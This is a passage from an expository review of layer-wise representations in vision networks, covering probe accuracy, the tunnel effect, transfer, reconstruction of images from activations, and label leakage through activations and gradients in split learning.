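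AlexNet, a close relative of Zeiler and Fergus's network, barely formed clusters. At its output, only 37% of an image's nearest neighbours shared its class, and the index was 0.05. So layer 7's high classifier scores in the Caltech table don't imply that its activations form one neat group per class.

### Where accuracy levels off

In a network with more layers than its task needs, probe accuracy can stop rising well before the last layer. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) trained several networks on small photographs and identified the first layer where a linear probe reached 95% of the network's final accuracy.

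| Network | Layers | Trained on CIFAR-10 | Trained on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 13 | layer 4 | not reported |
| VGG-19, a plain convnet | 19 | layer 7 | layer 8 |
| ResNet-34 | 34 | layer 20 | layer 29 |

They call the layers up to this point the extractor and the remaining layers the tunnel. Inside the tunnel, the number of dimensions the activations occupy falls until it is close to the number of classes. Adding layers to the fully connected network lengthened only the tunnel, which began at the fourth layer regardless of the total depth.

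The 95% threshold is somewhat arbitrary. If a network's final accuracy is 90%, the tunnel begins where a probe reaches 85.5%, so the tunnel may still contribute up to 4.5 points. Raising the threshold to 98% moved the start of ResNet-34's tunnel on CIFAR-10 from layer 20 to layer 29, but did not move the start of VGG-19's.

A trained network can still depend on the layers where the curve is flat. The tunnel's weights changed little during training, yet when Masarczyk and colleagues reset them to their starting values, performance deteriorated significantly. The later layers had adapted to one another and to the output layer. But when they trained shorter versions of VGG-19 from scratch, accuracy stayed about the same until the network had fewer layers than the original extractor.

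Fröhlich and colleagues trained a small vision transformer on CIFAR-100 and probed five of its blocks every ten epochs. Separability rose in all five blocks at first, then fell in the early blocks while it continued to rise in the later ones. This was a decline over training time, which is easy to mistake for a decline with depth, and it widened the gap between early and late blocks. The decline also occurred in versions with four and eight blocks and on a second dataset.

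### New classes and shifted images

The Caltech table tests a network on classes other than those it was trained to recognise, so it measures transfer as well as separability. Zeiler and Fergus attribute their good results to the similarity between the Caltech datasets and ImageNet. On PASCAL VOC 2012, a new softmax classifier on their network's top layer averaged 79.0%, against 82.2% for the best competing method. PASCAL images are full scenes that may contain several objects, but the classifier could name only one, so the lower score may be partly due to the classifier rather than the features.

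Researchers often explain such results by saying that early layers learn general features and later layers learn features specific to the training classes. An influential source for this view is *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), by Yosinski, Clune, Bengio and Lipson.

The toy layers show how this could happen. Suppose the direction along which the dogs vary, from (3, 1) to (7, 5), represents the animal's size. By layer C, the two extremes are only a quarter as far apart. Dogs are as easy to tell from cats as before, but a new task that depends on size would have a much weaker signal. A linear probe could amplify that signal again if there were no noise, but with few examples and a penalty on large weights, the probe would probably do worse.

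Masarczyk and colleagues tested this by training networks on CIFAR-10 and probing them with ten classes from CIFAR-100. In most of their experiments, accuracy on the new classes peaked at the last layer before the tunnel and then fell. When they increased the number of training classes, the tunnel became shorter and accuracy began to fall at a later layer.

Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, doubted that results from such small images and so few classes would hold in general. They trained 64 networks under varied conditions and probed every layer of each on eight other datasets, using 8,604 probes in all. Their main score is the percentage of the best layer's accuracy on a new dataset that the last hidden layer retains. If the best layer reaches 60% and the last hidden layer 45%, the score is 75%.

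By this score, 39 of the 64 networks had a strong tunnel, retaining less than 80% on average. Another 13 had a medium tunnel, 8 a weak one and 4 practically none. Harun and colleagues then compared networks in pairs to estimate the effect of single changes.

| Change | Retained before | Retained after |
|---|---|---|
| Training on random crops and mirror images | 64.3% | 78.4% |
| Removing max pooling from the first two stages | 64.9% | 84.4% |
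| Increasing depth from 11 to 17 layers | 89.2% | 69.4% |

More training classes helped a great deal, even with the total number of images fixed at 10,000, and larger images also helped. Of eight widely used networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, most had no tunnel, and ResNet-50 had only a weak one. The fall in late layers is therefore real, but it mostly affects deep networks trained on narrow data. Most of the 64 networks had been trained on 100 classes or fewer, so the count of 39 is a poor guide to how common strong tunnels are in practical use.

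Harun and colleagues also found that the layer where accuracy on the training classes saturates is a poor guide to where accuracy on new datasets starts to fall. In one 17-layer network trained on 32 × 32 pixel images, a probe for the training classes reached 95% of the final accuracy at layer 14, but accuracy on new datasets had been falling since layer 9.

The two groups disagree about whether the tunnel learns anything task-specific. Masarczyk and colleagues trained VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five, saving the late layers after each stage. Combining the first stage's early layers with the second stage's late layers left accuracy on the first five classes at about 92%. Harun and colleagues repeated the swap with ResNet-18 and two sets of 50 ImageNet classes, and accuracy fell from 64.0% to 37.6%. The late layers may do little more than compress classes that the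 early layers have already separated when there are only five, but they apparently still learn features when there are 50.

Late layers can also do worse than earlier ones when the classes stay the same but the images change. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) compared layers on several such shifts. The layer just before the last hidden layer beat the last hidden layer on every dataset, whether or not the probe was trained on shifted images. The best layer varied, and on photographs of celebrity faces it was earlier still.

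Vision transformers follow the same pattern. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) attributes the weaker performance of their final layers to the mismatch between training and test images. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) found that the best layer to probe moves earlier as this mismatch grows. When the mismatch was large, the best features came from inside the block, just after the activation function of its feedforward part, rather than from the block's output, where researchers usually attach the probe. When reusing a network for a new task, it is therefore better to choose the layer using held-out images from that task.

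### Networks trained without labels, or with wrong ones

The argument for a rise towards the output doesn't apply to networks trained without class labels. iGPT is a transformer that learns to predict the pixels of an image one after another. Doimo found that the share of an image's nearest neighbours in iGPT belonging to the same ImageNet class rose to 35% at layer 20, in the middle of the network, and then dropped to zero by the end. The peak was almost as high as the share at the output of AlexNet, which was trained on the labels. iGPT's last layers have to produce pixel values, so activations that group images by object are probably of little use there.

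This measurement counts matching neighbours and doesn't use a probe. A linear classifier might still separate the classes in the last layers, where neighbours no longer match, as it did in the ResNet-152 layers before neighbours began to match.

Training without labels doesn't always make discriminability peak in the middle layers. Harun and colleagues downloaded eight ImageNet networks, five of them trained without labels, and most of those five showed no fall in the late layers on new datasets. The peak seems to depend on what the network is trained to output. Reproducing pixels requires fine detail, so the late layers may return to it, whereas giving similar outputs for two crops of the same photograph doesn't require it.

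Networks trained on random labels show even more clearly that the final layers adapt to whatever objective the network is trained on. Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (*On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks*, 2021) gave random labels to part of the CIFAR-100 training set and trained VGG-16 until it had memorised them. They measured how separable the mislabelled images were by their random labels and by their true ones. Their measure, manifold capacity, is the number of classes per dimension that a hyperplane can typically divide into two arbitrary groups.

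Early in training, when accuracy on new images was highest, the true classes of the mislabelled images became more separable with depth, even though training pushed the network towards the wrong labels. The network had learned features from the correctly labelled images that also applied to the mislabelled ones. By the end of training, the early layers had hardly changed, but the last few layers grouped the mislabelled images by their random labels and had mixed their true classes together again.

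On these images, discriminability rose with depth for one set of labels and fell in the last layers for the other. Stephenson and colleagues confirmed that the memorising took place in the last few layers. When they reset those layers' weights to their values from earlier in training, accuracy on new images recovered.

Graziani, Müller and Andrearczyk (2019), in *Interpreting Intentionally Flawed Models with Linear Probes*, reached a similar conclusion with simpler properties. They trained fully connected networks with six hidden layers on handwritten digits, randomising between none and all of the labels. They then used linear probes to estimate properties such as the digit's area. The first layer gave the best estimates, and randomising more labels did not make them worse. The deeper the layer, the more the random labels reduced the probes' accuracy. Area is not a class, so this is evidence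 about which information stays easy to read rather than about class separability.

### Removing layers from the network

Zeiler and Fergus also tested depth directly by removing layers from their copy of AlexNet and training each reduced version from scratch on ImageNet. The table gives top-1 errors in per cent.

| Version | Training error | Validation error |
|---|---|---|
| All layers | 35.1 | 40.5 |
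| Without layer 7 | 27.4 | 40.0 |
| Without layers 3 and 4 | 41.8 | 45.4 |
| Without layers 6 and 7 | 27.4 | 44.8 |
| Without layers 3, 4, 6 and 7 | 71.1 | 71.3 |

Removing either pair of layers raised the error by 4 to 5 points. Removing both pairs raised it by almost 31 points, compared with about 9 if the effects had added up. Zeiler and Fergus conclude that a minimum depth matters more than any particular group of layers. The results from shorter versions of VGG-19 fit this, since they also kept their accuracy until too few layers remained.

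The reduced networks failed for different reasons. Without layers 6 and 7, the network fitted its training images better than the full network, but the gap between training and validation error grew from 5.4 points to 17.4. Removing these layers also removed their dropout, which limits overfitting. With all four layers removed, the network could not fit even its training images, and its training and validation errors were nearly equal.

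Layer removal compares different networks, each of which has learned new features to make up for what is missing, so it does not show whether each layer is more discriminative than the one below. Probes can show this because they compare the layers of one trained network. Removing layer 7 slightly lowered the validation error, to 40.0%, even though an SVM on Caltech-256 was 6 points more accurate with layer 7 features than with layer 5 features. A layer can improve on those below it and still be dispensable, because a network trained without it can do the same work in its other layers.

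A network could also need all its layers and still show no rise in probe accuracy until the last one, because a layer that doesn't help a linear classifier may still prepare the input for a later ReLU. The large error of the version with four layers removed is therefore compatible with many different probe curves.

The experiment also doesn't isolate depth, because the smallest version had far fewer weights than the full network as well as fewer layers. Layers 6 and 7 contain most of the full network's weights. A cleaner test would widen the remaining layers until the number of weights matched.

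## What a layer's activations reveal about the input image

People often reason that early layers keep photographic detail and deep layers keep only what the class requires, so sharing a deep layer's activations should not reveal the photograph. This conclusion matters for privacy in split inference, where a phone runs the first layers of a network and sends the activations to a server that runs the rest.

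The argument relies on an unstated assumption that more discriminative layers are less informative about the input. A linear probe does not test what a layer contains besides the class. A layer could consist of all the pixels of a photograph plus one unit that is 1 for Pomeranians and 0 for everything else. It would identify Pomeranians perfectly and still contain the whole photograph. The data processing inequality implies that later layers cannot gain information about the image, but not that they must lose any.

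A layer can also tighten the classes without losing information. In the toy layers of dogs and cats, the spread within each class shrank to a quarter between layer A and layer C. We can undo this exactly by stretching each class around its mean. The dog at (4.5, 2.5) in layer C lies (−0.5, −0.5) from its class mean of (5, 3), and moving it four times as far from the mean gives (3, 1), its position in layer A. To find out what a real layer keeps, we have to try to reconstruct the image from its activations, which researchers call inversion.

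### Searching for an image that gives the same activations

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the image produces nearly the same activations as the original. If Φ(x) is the layer's representation of image x, and Φ₀ is the representation to invert, they minimise

‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + λR(x).

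The first term measures the mismatch between the activations. R(x) is a simple image prior, an assumption about what photographs look like. It penalises pixel values outside the normal range and large differences between neighbouring pixels. Unlike a deconvnet, the method uses no switches, so all its information about the original photograph comes from the layer.

Activations from the first few layers of a copy of AlexNet were enough to reconstruct the input image almost exactly. Reconstructions from all the convolutional layers still resembled the image but became fuzzier with depth. Those from the fully connected layers contained similar parts in different arrangements. For a photograph of a flamingo, reconstructions from layer 7 and the class scores contained several copies of the bird at different positions and sizes.

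The reported errors compare activations, not pixels, so they do not follow this pattern. The class scores had the lowest error of any layer, 8.5%, although the images recovered from them looked least like the originals. With a weaker prior, the error fell to 5.3%, and the results barely resembled natural images. A low error shows only that the search found an image whose activations at that layer almost match the original's. *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* (2026) points out that when many images fit, the one the search returns also depends on the starting point and the prior.

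### Training a network to reconstruct the image

Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a second network, a decoder, to turn activations back into pixels. For a decoder f, they minimised the average of

‖x − f(Φ(x))‖²

over the ImageNet training images. The best possible decoder returns the average of all the images that could have produced the activations, weighted by how common they are. If a pixel is equally likely to be 0 or 1 given the activations, the decoder outputs 0.5. Blur therefore marks what the activations leave uncertain.

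The decoder's images from AlexNet's convolutional layers looked very similar to the originals, with fine detail fading gradually. The error roughly doubled between layer 5 and layer 6. Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions from the higher layers had lost the colours and positions of objects, but this decoder recovered both even from the class scores. The two networks were almost identical, so the information must have been in the layers they tested, and their search missed it. Failing to recover something from a layer is therefore weak evidence that the layer lacks it, as is also the case with probes.

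Dosovitskiy and Brox made green and blue versions of a photograph of a red apple, and their decoder recovered the colour from the class scores alone. The reconstruction depended mostly on the small scores of the 995 lowest-ranked classes and little on the five highest scores. A service that returns every class score can therefore reveal much more about a photograph than one that returns only the top label.

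Rounding the activations may not remove much information about the image. When the researchers replaced every non-zero activation in layer 6 with the same fixed value, the reconstructions hardly changed, so the pattern of which units were active carried almost all the recoverable information.

### Detail that the layer did not keep

A decoder also learns what photographs usually look like and can use this to fill gaps. Dosovitskiy and Brox showed this with HOG, a hand-designed description of edge directions, which they computed from greyscale images. It contained no colour, yet their decoder often gave sky, sea and grass the right colours. In other cases it left areas grey or produced the wrong colour. A green lawn in a reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that the layer kept the colour, but an unusual colour, such as a blue apple's, is good evidence.

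More powerful priors make it harder to judge what the activations reveal. *DRAG* (Lei, Chen and Chen, 2025) reconstructed 30 photographs from CLIP's vision transformer using a diffusion model trained on a large collection of images as the prior, then repeated the test with one trained only on bedrooms. The table gives the structural similarity to the original photograph, where 1 means identical. The simple prior is a smoothness penalty much like Mahendran and Vedaldi's.

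| Layer | Simple prior | Diffusion model, varied images | Diffusion model, bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 6 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| 12 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.40 |

At layer 3, the choice of diffusion model makes almost no difference, so the activations nearly determine the image. At layer 12, the bedroom model does barely better than the simple prior. Invented detail explains only part of the gap between the two diffusion models, because a suitable prior also steers the search towards the right image. But a good reconstruction from a deep layer combines information the layer kept with information the prior supplied, and the score alone doesn't measure how much came from each.

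### Recent reconstructions from highly discriminative layers

The same study found a similar decline in a convnet, CLIP's version of ResNet-50. With the general diffusion model, similarity was 0.93 after the first block the researchers tested, 0.79 after the fourth and 0.52 after the fifth. Depth makes reconstruction harder, but estimates from older methods overstated privacy. At layer 12 of the transformer DINOv2, for example, similarity rose from 0.44 with the simple prior to 0.76 with the diffusion model.

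High discriminability and good reconstruction can also occur together. In *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained decoders for frozen vision transformers and compared them with SD-VAE, a network built to compress and reconstruct images. A linear probe on DINOv2's output reached 84.5% on ImageNet, against about 8% for SD-VAE, and the images decoded from DINOv2 also had a better rFID score (0.49 against 0.62, where lower is better). Because rFID compares the statistics of two sets of images, decoded images can score well by being realistic even if they don't each match their originals. The score therefore doesn't show how much of a particular photograph can be recovered from the activations.

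Lei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Super-Resolution in the Right Latent Space*, measured probe accuracy and reconstruction quality in every layer of DINOv3-L, a later model in the same family. From the first layer to the last, probe accuracy rose from 6.5% to 83.6%, while reconstruction quality fell from 40.95 to 28.09 decibels. For pixels scaled from 0 to 1, the typical error grew from about 0.9% of the brightness range to 3.9%. Even the last layer's reconstructions closely matched the originals, but the decoder had been fitted to just a few images. It could have learned to identify each one and output a memorised copy, so the last layer may retain much less detail from a new photograph than these results suggest.

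Errors in the activations may not prevent reconstruction. Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, added noise to the activations of the convnet VGG19 and then inverted them. In the lower layers, noisy activations with a correlation of only 0.3 with the originals could still give images whose pixels had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the photograph. These layers have many more activations than are needed to specify a natural image, so the errors partly cancel. The higher layers tolerated less noise.

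Reconstructions can also omit information that a layer still has. In *On Task Scope and Information Retention in Source Coding*, Furutanpey and Bunte (2026) reconstructed photographs of two similar birds, the indigo bunting and the blue grosbeak, from the later blocks of a ResNet-50. The chestnut wing patch that distinguishes the birds faded from the later reconstructions. But classifiers trained on the activations at block 16 told the species apart 93.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for classifiers that used the reconstructed images. The test had only 60 photographs, so the difference is six or seven of them.

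### Is training responsible for the loss?

Dosovitskiy and Brox also trained AlexNet's weights together with the decoder's to reproduce images, which made reconstruction from layer 5 almost perfect. They used the difference from the ordinary AlexNet to estimate what training for classification discards. That comparison lacks a control with random weights, and such a network might lose just as much.

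*Depth and Representation in Vision Models* (Badger, 2022) compared a trained and an untrained ResNet-50 on a photograph of a Dalmatian. In the trained network, reconstructions from the first three of five stages kept the dog's exact pattern of spots, but those from the fourth stage onward showed a different pattern. In the untrained network, the spots disappeared at the fourth stage. That stage outputs over 369,000 numbers, more than the 268,203 in the image, so it is not short of space.

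Badger attributes the loss of detail to different images giving nearly the same activations. As the search went on in the untrained network, the activations came closer to the target while the image moved further from the original. This can happen even if no two images give exactly the same activations, because a network may shrink some differences between images so much that a search cannot use them. The evidence comes from a handful of images, but it suggests that losing detail with depth does not by itself show that the network has learned to ignore details irrelevant to the class.

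### How much of its own input each layer keeps

Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, separated the layers' contributions by asking how well one can reconstruct a layer's own input from its output. They tested nine convnets trained on ImageNet. For each convolutional layer, they took the patch of input that a filter reads at one position and the layer's outputs at that position. They then fitted a linear decoder on patches from 40,000 images and tested it on patches from 8,000 others. The recoverability of the input patches X from their reconstructions X̂ is

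R² = 1 − MSE(X, X̂) / Var(X),

the share of the patches' variance that the decoder recovers. A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and always guessing the average patch scores 0.

For filters larger than 1 × 1, recoverability started near 1.0 in seven of the nine networks and fell to between 0.1 and 0.4 by the last layer. In MobileNetV2, it fell only to 0.66. In EfficientNet-B0, it rose from 0.49 to 0.79 at the very end.

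None of these figures measures how much of the original photograph survives. If an early layer discards the background, a later layer can pass on everything it receives and score 1.0 without containing any background. The rise in EfficientNet-B0 therefore does not mean that lost parts of the photograph reappeared.

A low score can also mislead, by understating how much information a layer keeps. For example, a layer with 128 filters, each 3 × 3, that reads 128 maps with a stride of 1 outputs as many numbers as it receives. At each position, however, it takes in 1,152 numbers and outputs 128, a ninefold reduction. Neighbouring positions read overlapping patches, so a decoder with access to the neighbouring outputs might recover much more. The researchers also found that wider, nonlinear decoders did better than linear ones in layers that compress their input, and they treat their scores as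 lower bounds.

Compression predicted recoverability more consistently than depth. To measure compression, the researchers divided the number of directions needed to explain 98% of the variation in a layer's input patches by the number of outputs at each position. The rank correlation between this ratio and recoverability ranged from −0.55 to −0.91 across the networks. Depth predicted recoverability very well in VGG16 (−0.97), where every layer is of the same type, but not significantly in ResNet-50 or MobileNetV2, which alternate between widening and narrowing layers. In ResNet-50, the widening layers scored close to 1.0 at every depth.

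Four ResNet-50 layers of identical shape show why the content of the input matters as well as the layer's size.

| Layer | Effective compression | Recoverability |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6.9 | 0.52 |
| Second | 3.5 | 0.85 |
| Third | 6.8 | 0.52 |
| Fourth | 7.6 | 0.38 |

Training had a small and inconsistent effect on recoverability. The researchers replaced each layer's weights with random ones while keeping its input the same. On average, recoverability was 0.103 lower with the learned weights than with random ones in AlexNet, 0.003 lower in ResNet-50, and 0.039 higher in an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. In ResNet-50, opposite effects seem to cancel. Giving the random weights the directions of the learned filters raised recoverability, but matching how often the learned units are active lowered it. These results agree with Badger's finding that much of the loss of image information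 comes from the architecture.

### Classifiers that discard nothing

A convolutional network can classify images accurately even if its convolutional layers discard no information about the input. In *i-RevNet*, Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018) built a network whose input can be recovered exactly from its last convolutional layer. On ImageNet, it was as accurate as ordinary residual networks with a similar number of layers.

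Such a network uses blocks that anyone can run backwards. A block splits its input into two halves, a and b, and outputs

(b, a + F(b)),

where F can be any stack of filters and ReLUs. To invert it, one reads b from the first half of the output, computes F(b) again and subtracts it from the second half. For example, if a = 3, b = 2 and F(b) = relu(2b − 1) = 3, the output is (2, 6), and 6 − 3 gives back a = 3. F itself need not be invertible. In place of pooling, the network rearranges neighbouring values into extra feature maps, which loses nothing.

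i-RevNet shows that a layer can be highly discriminative and still contain the entire input image. In an ordinary convnet, however, pooling and ReLUs discard values that i-RevNet would keep, and reconstructions from AlexNet's deep layers are visibly incomplete. Even i-RevNet's final step, which turns the last convolutional layer into class scores, is not invertible.

### Do networks compress their inputs during training?

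A well-known theory holds that training makes a network discard information about the input. Spiridonov and colleagues recount its history. In 2015, Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed analysing each layer by its mutual information with the input and with the label, an approach called the information bottleneck. In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that small fully connected networks first gain information about the label and then, in a longer phase, lose information about the input.

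In 2018, Saxe and colleagues found no such compression phase in networks with ReLUs. In 2019, Gabrié and colleagues found that compression can occur with ReLUs if the input contains information irrelevant to the task. In 2023, Wickstrøm and colleagues reported both phases in VGG16 on CIFAR-10. Spiridonov and colleagues cite Geiger's 2020 review, *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, for the conclusion that the results depend heavily on how one estimates mutual information.

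The toy layers show how this can happen. A common estimator sorts activations into bins and treats values in the same bin as equal. With bins of width 2, starting at 0, the six animals in layer A fall into six different cells, so the estimate is log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. In layer C, all three dogs share one cell and all three cats share another, so the estimate is 1 bit. With bins of width 0.5, the estimate for layer C is also 2.6 bits. The map from A to C is invertible, so the apparent loss with wide bins comes from the tighter clusters.

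Both sides may therefore be describing real effects. Networks often do pull images of the same class together, as in neural collapse, but whether this removes information depends on how precisely one can read the activations. Tight clusters protect privacy only if something such as noise or coarse rounding limits that precision.

### Choosing where to cut the network

Splitting the network at a later layer usually makes reconstruction harder, but it does not guarantee protection by itself, and the device has to do more of the computation. *Measuring and Controlling Split Layer Privacy Leakage Using Fisher Information* (Maeng, Kariyappa and colleagues, 2022) proposed adding random noise to the activations before sending them, which makes it possible to calculate a limit on how accurately the input can be reconstructed.

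Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the shared activations with respect to the d input values, and σ the standard deviation of the noise. The Fisher information matrix is JᵀJ / σ². It is large when a small change in the image moves the activations by much more than the noise does. For any unbiased reconstruction, one whose average over the noise equals the true image, the mean squared error per input value is at least

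d / Tr(JᵀJ / σ²).

Suppose one pixel x produces the activation 3x, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.6. The Fisher information is 9 / 0.36 = 25, so the squared error is at least 1/25, or 0.04. If the layer shrinks the activation to 0.3x, the bound rises to 4. Without noise, the bound is zero however much the layer shrinks its input.

Maeng and colleagues applied the method to an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, which had 93.1% accuracy before they added noise. The table shows its accuracy after they added enough noise to set the bound at 10. For the last column, they also inserted a small layer before the noise to reduce the number of feature maps.

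| Cut | Noise only | Noise and fewer maps |
|---|---|---|
| After the first convolution | 9.9% | 10.5% |
| After block 4 | 17.8% | 85.0% |
| After block 6 | 91.3% | 92.6% |

The same bound destroys accuracy at an early cut (guessing would give 10%) but barely reduces it at a late one. This is the best argument for cutting late, and it depends on the layer's sensitivity to its input rather than on its probe accuracy.

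The bound does not cover attackers who use an image prior, because their reconstructions are biased. In this experiment the pixels had a variance of about 1, so always guessing the average image would give an error of about 1, far below the supposed minimum of 10. Maeng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but found that their measure still tracked the quality of reconstructions made with a smoothness prior, and that a bound of 10 prevented recognisable results at every cut. They did not report testing a diffusion model as the prior.

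At the deepest cut, their attack failed even with little added noise, but a different attack might have succeeded. Lei, Chen and Chen tested a defence that removes some channels before sending the rest. For reconstructions from layer 12 of CLIP, its strongest setting reduced similarity with the original images to 0.08, but similarity rose to 0.46 after they adapted their method to the defence.

Someone choosing a cut should therefore measure leakage at each candidate layer with the strongest reconstruction method available, using new images like those users will send. Running the same method on activations from a different photograph shows how much similarity comes from the prior alone. For a sensitive detail, such as a face or text on a document, it is safer to also train a classifier to detect it from the activations, since the wing patch was still detectable there after it had faded from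 the reconstructions.

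## What activations and gradients reveal about labels and training data

Someone who receives a layer's activations may want to infer a photograph's private label, or whether it was in the training set, rather than what it looked like. Two arguments use differences between layers to predict when these inferences will succeed. The first is that deeper activations separate the classes better, so sharing them exposes labels. *Clustering Label Inference Attack against Practical Split Learning* (Liu and Lyu, 2022) cites Zeiler and Fergus for the premise about class separation. The second is that deeper layers specialise in their training examples, so they reveal which ones were used in training.

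### Who holds what in split learning

Split learning trains one network across two parties, who exchange activations and gradients at an agreed layer, called the cut layer. *Label Leakage and Protection in Two-party Split Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from advertising. A media platform shows a company's advertisements to its users and knows what each user watches. Only the company knows who then buys, because purchases happen on its own website. The platform and the company want to predict purchases together without handing over their records.

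| | Platform | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Holds | viewing records and the lower layers | purchase labels and the upper layers |
| Receives | a gradient for each user | cut-layer activations for each user |

The two parties first match their records of the same users. Each training step then runs as follows:

1. The platform passes a batch of viewing records through the lower layers and sends the cut-layer activations to the company.
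2. The company runs the upper layers and computes the loss from its purchase labels.
3. The company updates the upper layers and returns the gradient of the loss with respect to each user's activations.
4. The platform uses these gradients to update the lower layers.

The platform never receives a label, but it knows which gradient belongs to which user. Label inference means recovering the labels without being given them. The studies below assume that the party attempting this follows the procedure and only analyses what it holds and receives.

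Labels can leak to the platform through its own activations, through the returned gradients, and through the lower layers, which it keeps after training.

### Activations that cluster by class

Liu and Lyu grouped the activations of trained networks on six image datasets into as many clusters as there were classes, then used one labelled example per class to name the clusters. Accuracy rose as the cut layer moved towards the output, as expected if deeper layers are more class-discriminative. The table gives their results, in per cent, for a cut at the last layer.

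| Dataset | Classes | Network's test accuracy | Labels recovered, training images | Labels recovered, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 10 | 98 | 89.1 | 88.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 10 | 90 | 62.1 | 64.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 79 | 99.7 | 72.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 50 | 81.4 | 26.0 |
| Dogs vs. Cats | 2 | 88 | 99.9 | 87.6 |
| Cancer tissue | 2 | 81 | 99.7 | 85.0 |

On Fashion-MNIST, the network classified 90% of new images correctly, but clustering recovered only 64.5% of their labels. Classes can be easy to separate without forming neat clusters, as also happened in AlexNet's output layer. A platform with more than one labelled example per class could probably get better results by training a linear probe instead of clustering.

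On CIFAR-100, the activations revealed the labels of 81% of the training images but only 26% of new images. The network had evidently grouped its training images by class much more tightly than it grouped new ones. As with probe accuracy, leakage measured on training images partly reflects memorisation.

The activations support only a prediction about a new user. Someone who watches what buyers watch but buys nothing will have activations similar to a buyer's.

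### Why gradients carry the label at every depth

The company's gradients depend on what the user actually did. Suppose the upper layers compute a single score h for "will buy" and turn it into a probability p, and let y be 1 for a buyer and 0 for anyone else. With the cross-entropy loss, the gradient at the cut layer is

g = (p − y) ∇h,

where ∇h is the derivative of the score with respect to the activations. ∇h does not depend on the label, but p − y is negative for every buyer and positive for everyone else.

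If two users each have a predicted probability of 0.1 and ∇h is (2, 1) for both, the gradient is (0.2, 0.1) for the user who did not buy and (−1.8, −0.9) for the buyer. The buyer's gradient points the opposite way and is nine times as long.

Gradients still depend on the label when the network is cut at a lower layer. The chain rule multiplies the gradient by more derivatives, but none of them depends on the label, so p − y, the predicted probabilities minus the true label, remains a factor all the way to the first layer. This is true even if the activations at the cut layer don't separate the classes. The argument that less discriminative layers reveal less about labels therefore applies to activations but not to gradients.

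Li and colleagues measured the effect with the leak AUC, which is the probability that a score computed from the gradient ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. It ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect recovery. On Criteo, an advertising dataset, the gradient's length alone gave a leak AUC above 0.9 at every point they examined in the first 500 training steps. Comparing the gradient's direction with that of one known positive example's gradient gave a leak AUC of 1.

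They also trained a network to detect skin cancer in photographs, with the cut after the fourth of six convolutional layers. The length and direction of the gradients both gave a leak AUC of about 1 throughout training. Gradients at the first layer still revealed the labels consistently.

The gradient's length is informative in these tasks because positive examples are rare and the network classifies them less confidently. Its direction is informative if ∇h points roughly the same way for every user, which Li and colleagues observed throughout training. They attribute this to activation functions such as the ReLU, whose slope is never negative. But the weights can be negative, so ∇h can still point in different directions for different users. If the score is relu(z) + relu(−z), for example, ∇h is 1 when z is positive and −1 when z is negative, so the sign of the gradient alone doesn't identify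 buyers. This would give buyers little protection, because the platform computed z itself and could restrict the comparison to users whose z has the same sign.

With more than two classes, p − y becomes a list with one entry per class, and only the entry for the true class is negative. The gradient is this list multiplied by a matrix of derivatives. If the matrix is similar across images, images of the same class get similar gradients. Liu and Lyu clustered the gradients at the last layer and recovered every training label in all six datasets. Accuracy stayed close to 100% at the other cut positions they compared.

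In the extreme case of a cut directly after the first layer, accuracy stayed above 96% on four datasets but fell to 74.5% on CIFAR-10 and 22.1% on CIFAR-100, where guessing would give 10% and 1%. The gradient at that cut has passed through many ReLUs, and different images activate different ones, so the matrix probably varies much more within a class. The label is still a factor in the gradient, but it is harder to recover by clustering.

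### How the cut affects a stronger method

*ExPLoit* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2021) fits a substitute for the upper layers and a set of guessed labels together, until they reproduce the gradients the platform received. The method needs no labelled examples, but the platform must know how common each class is. It groups images by class without identifying which class each group represents, and the accuracies below measure only the grouping.

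They tested two places to split a 21-layer residual network. When the label owner held only fully connected layers, the method recovered 99.96% of the labels on CIFAR-10 and 94.38% on CIFAR-100. When the label owner also held some convolutional layers, recovery on CIFAR-100 dropped to 65.74%.

Kariyappa and Qureshi say the drop occurred because a larger upper part is harder to imitate and because their substitute, which had only fully connected layers, resembled the smaller upper part more closely. The lower figure is therefore a poor estimate of what the gradients contain. A platform that guessed the architecture correctly might recover more.

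The best stage of training for recovering labels depends on the method. ExPLoit's accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 30.65% after one epoch, because a fixed substitute cannot imitate upper layers that are still changing quickly, but it rose to 94.38% after ten. Liu and Lyu recommend using clustering early in training, when it works best because the gradients have not yet shrunk towards zero. Withholding gradients from only one stage of training would therefore leave the labels exposed to one of these methods.

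### The lower layers after training

After training, the platform still has the lower layers, which the company's labels helped train. Chong Fu and colleagues showed in 2022 that a party in this position can add new upper layers and train them on a few labelled examples. The resulting classifier also works for people outside the training data, and this method doesn't use the returned gradients directly.

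When Kariyappa and Qureshi tested this approach, it recovered 91.46% of the labels on MNIST, 61.3% on CIFAR-10 and 15.3% on CIFAR-100. A discriminative cut layer helps, but it does not cap the share of labels recovered, because the platform can also keep training the lower layers. The number of labelled examples and the difficulty of the task matter at least as much.

### What it costs to protect the labels

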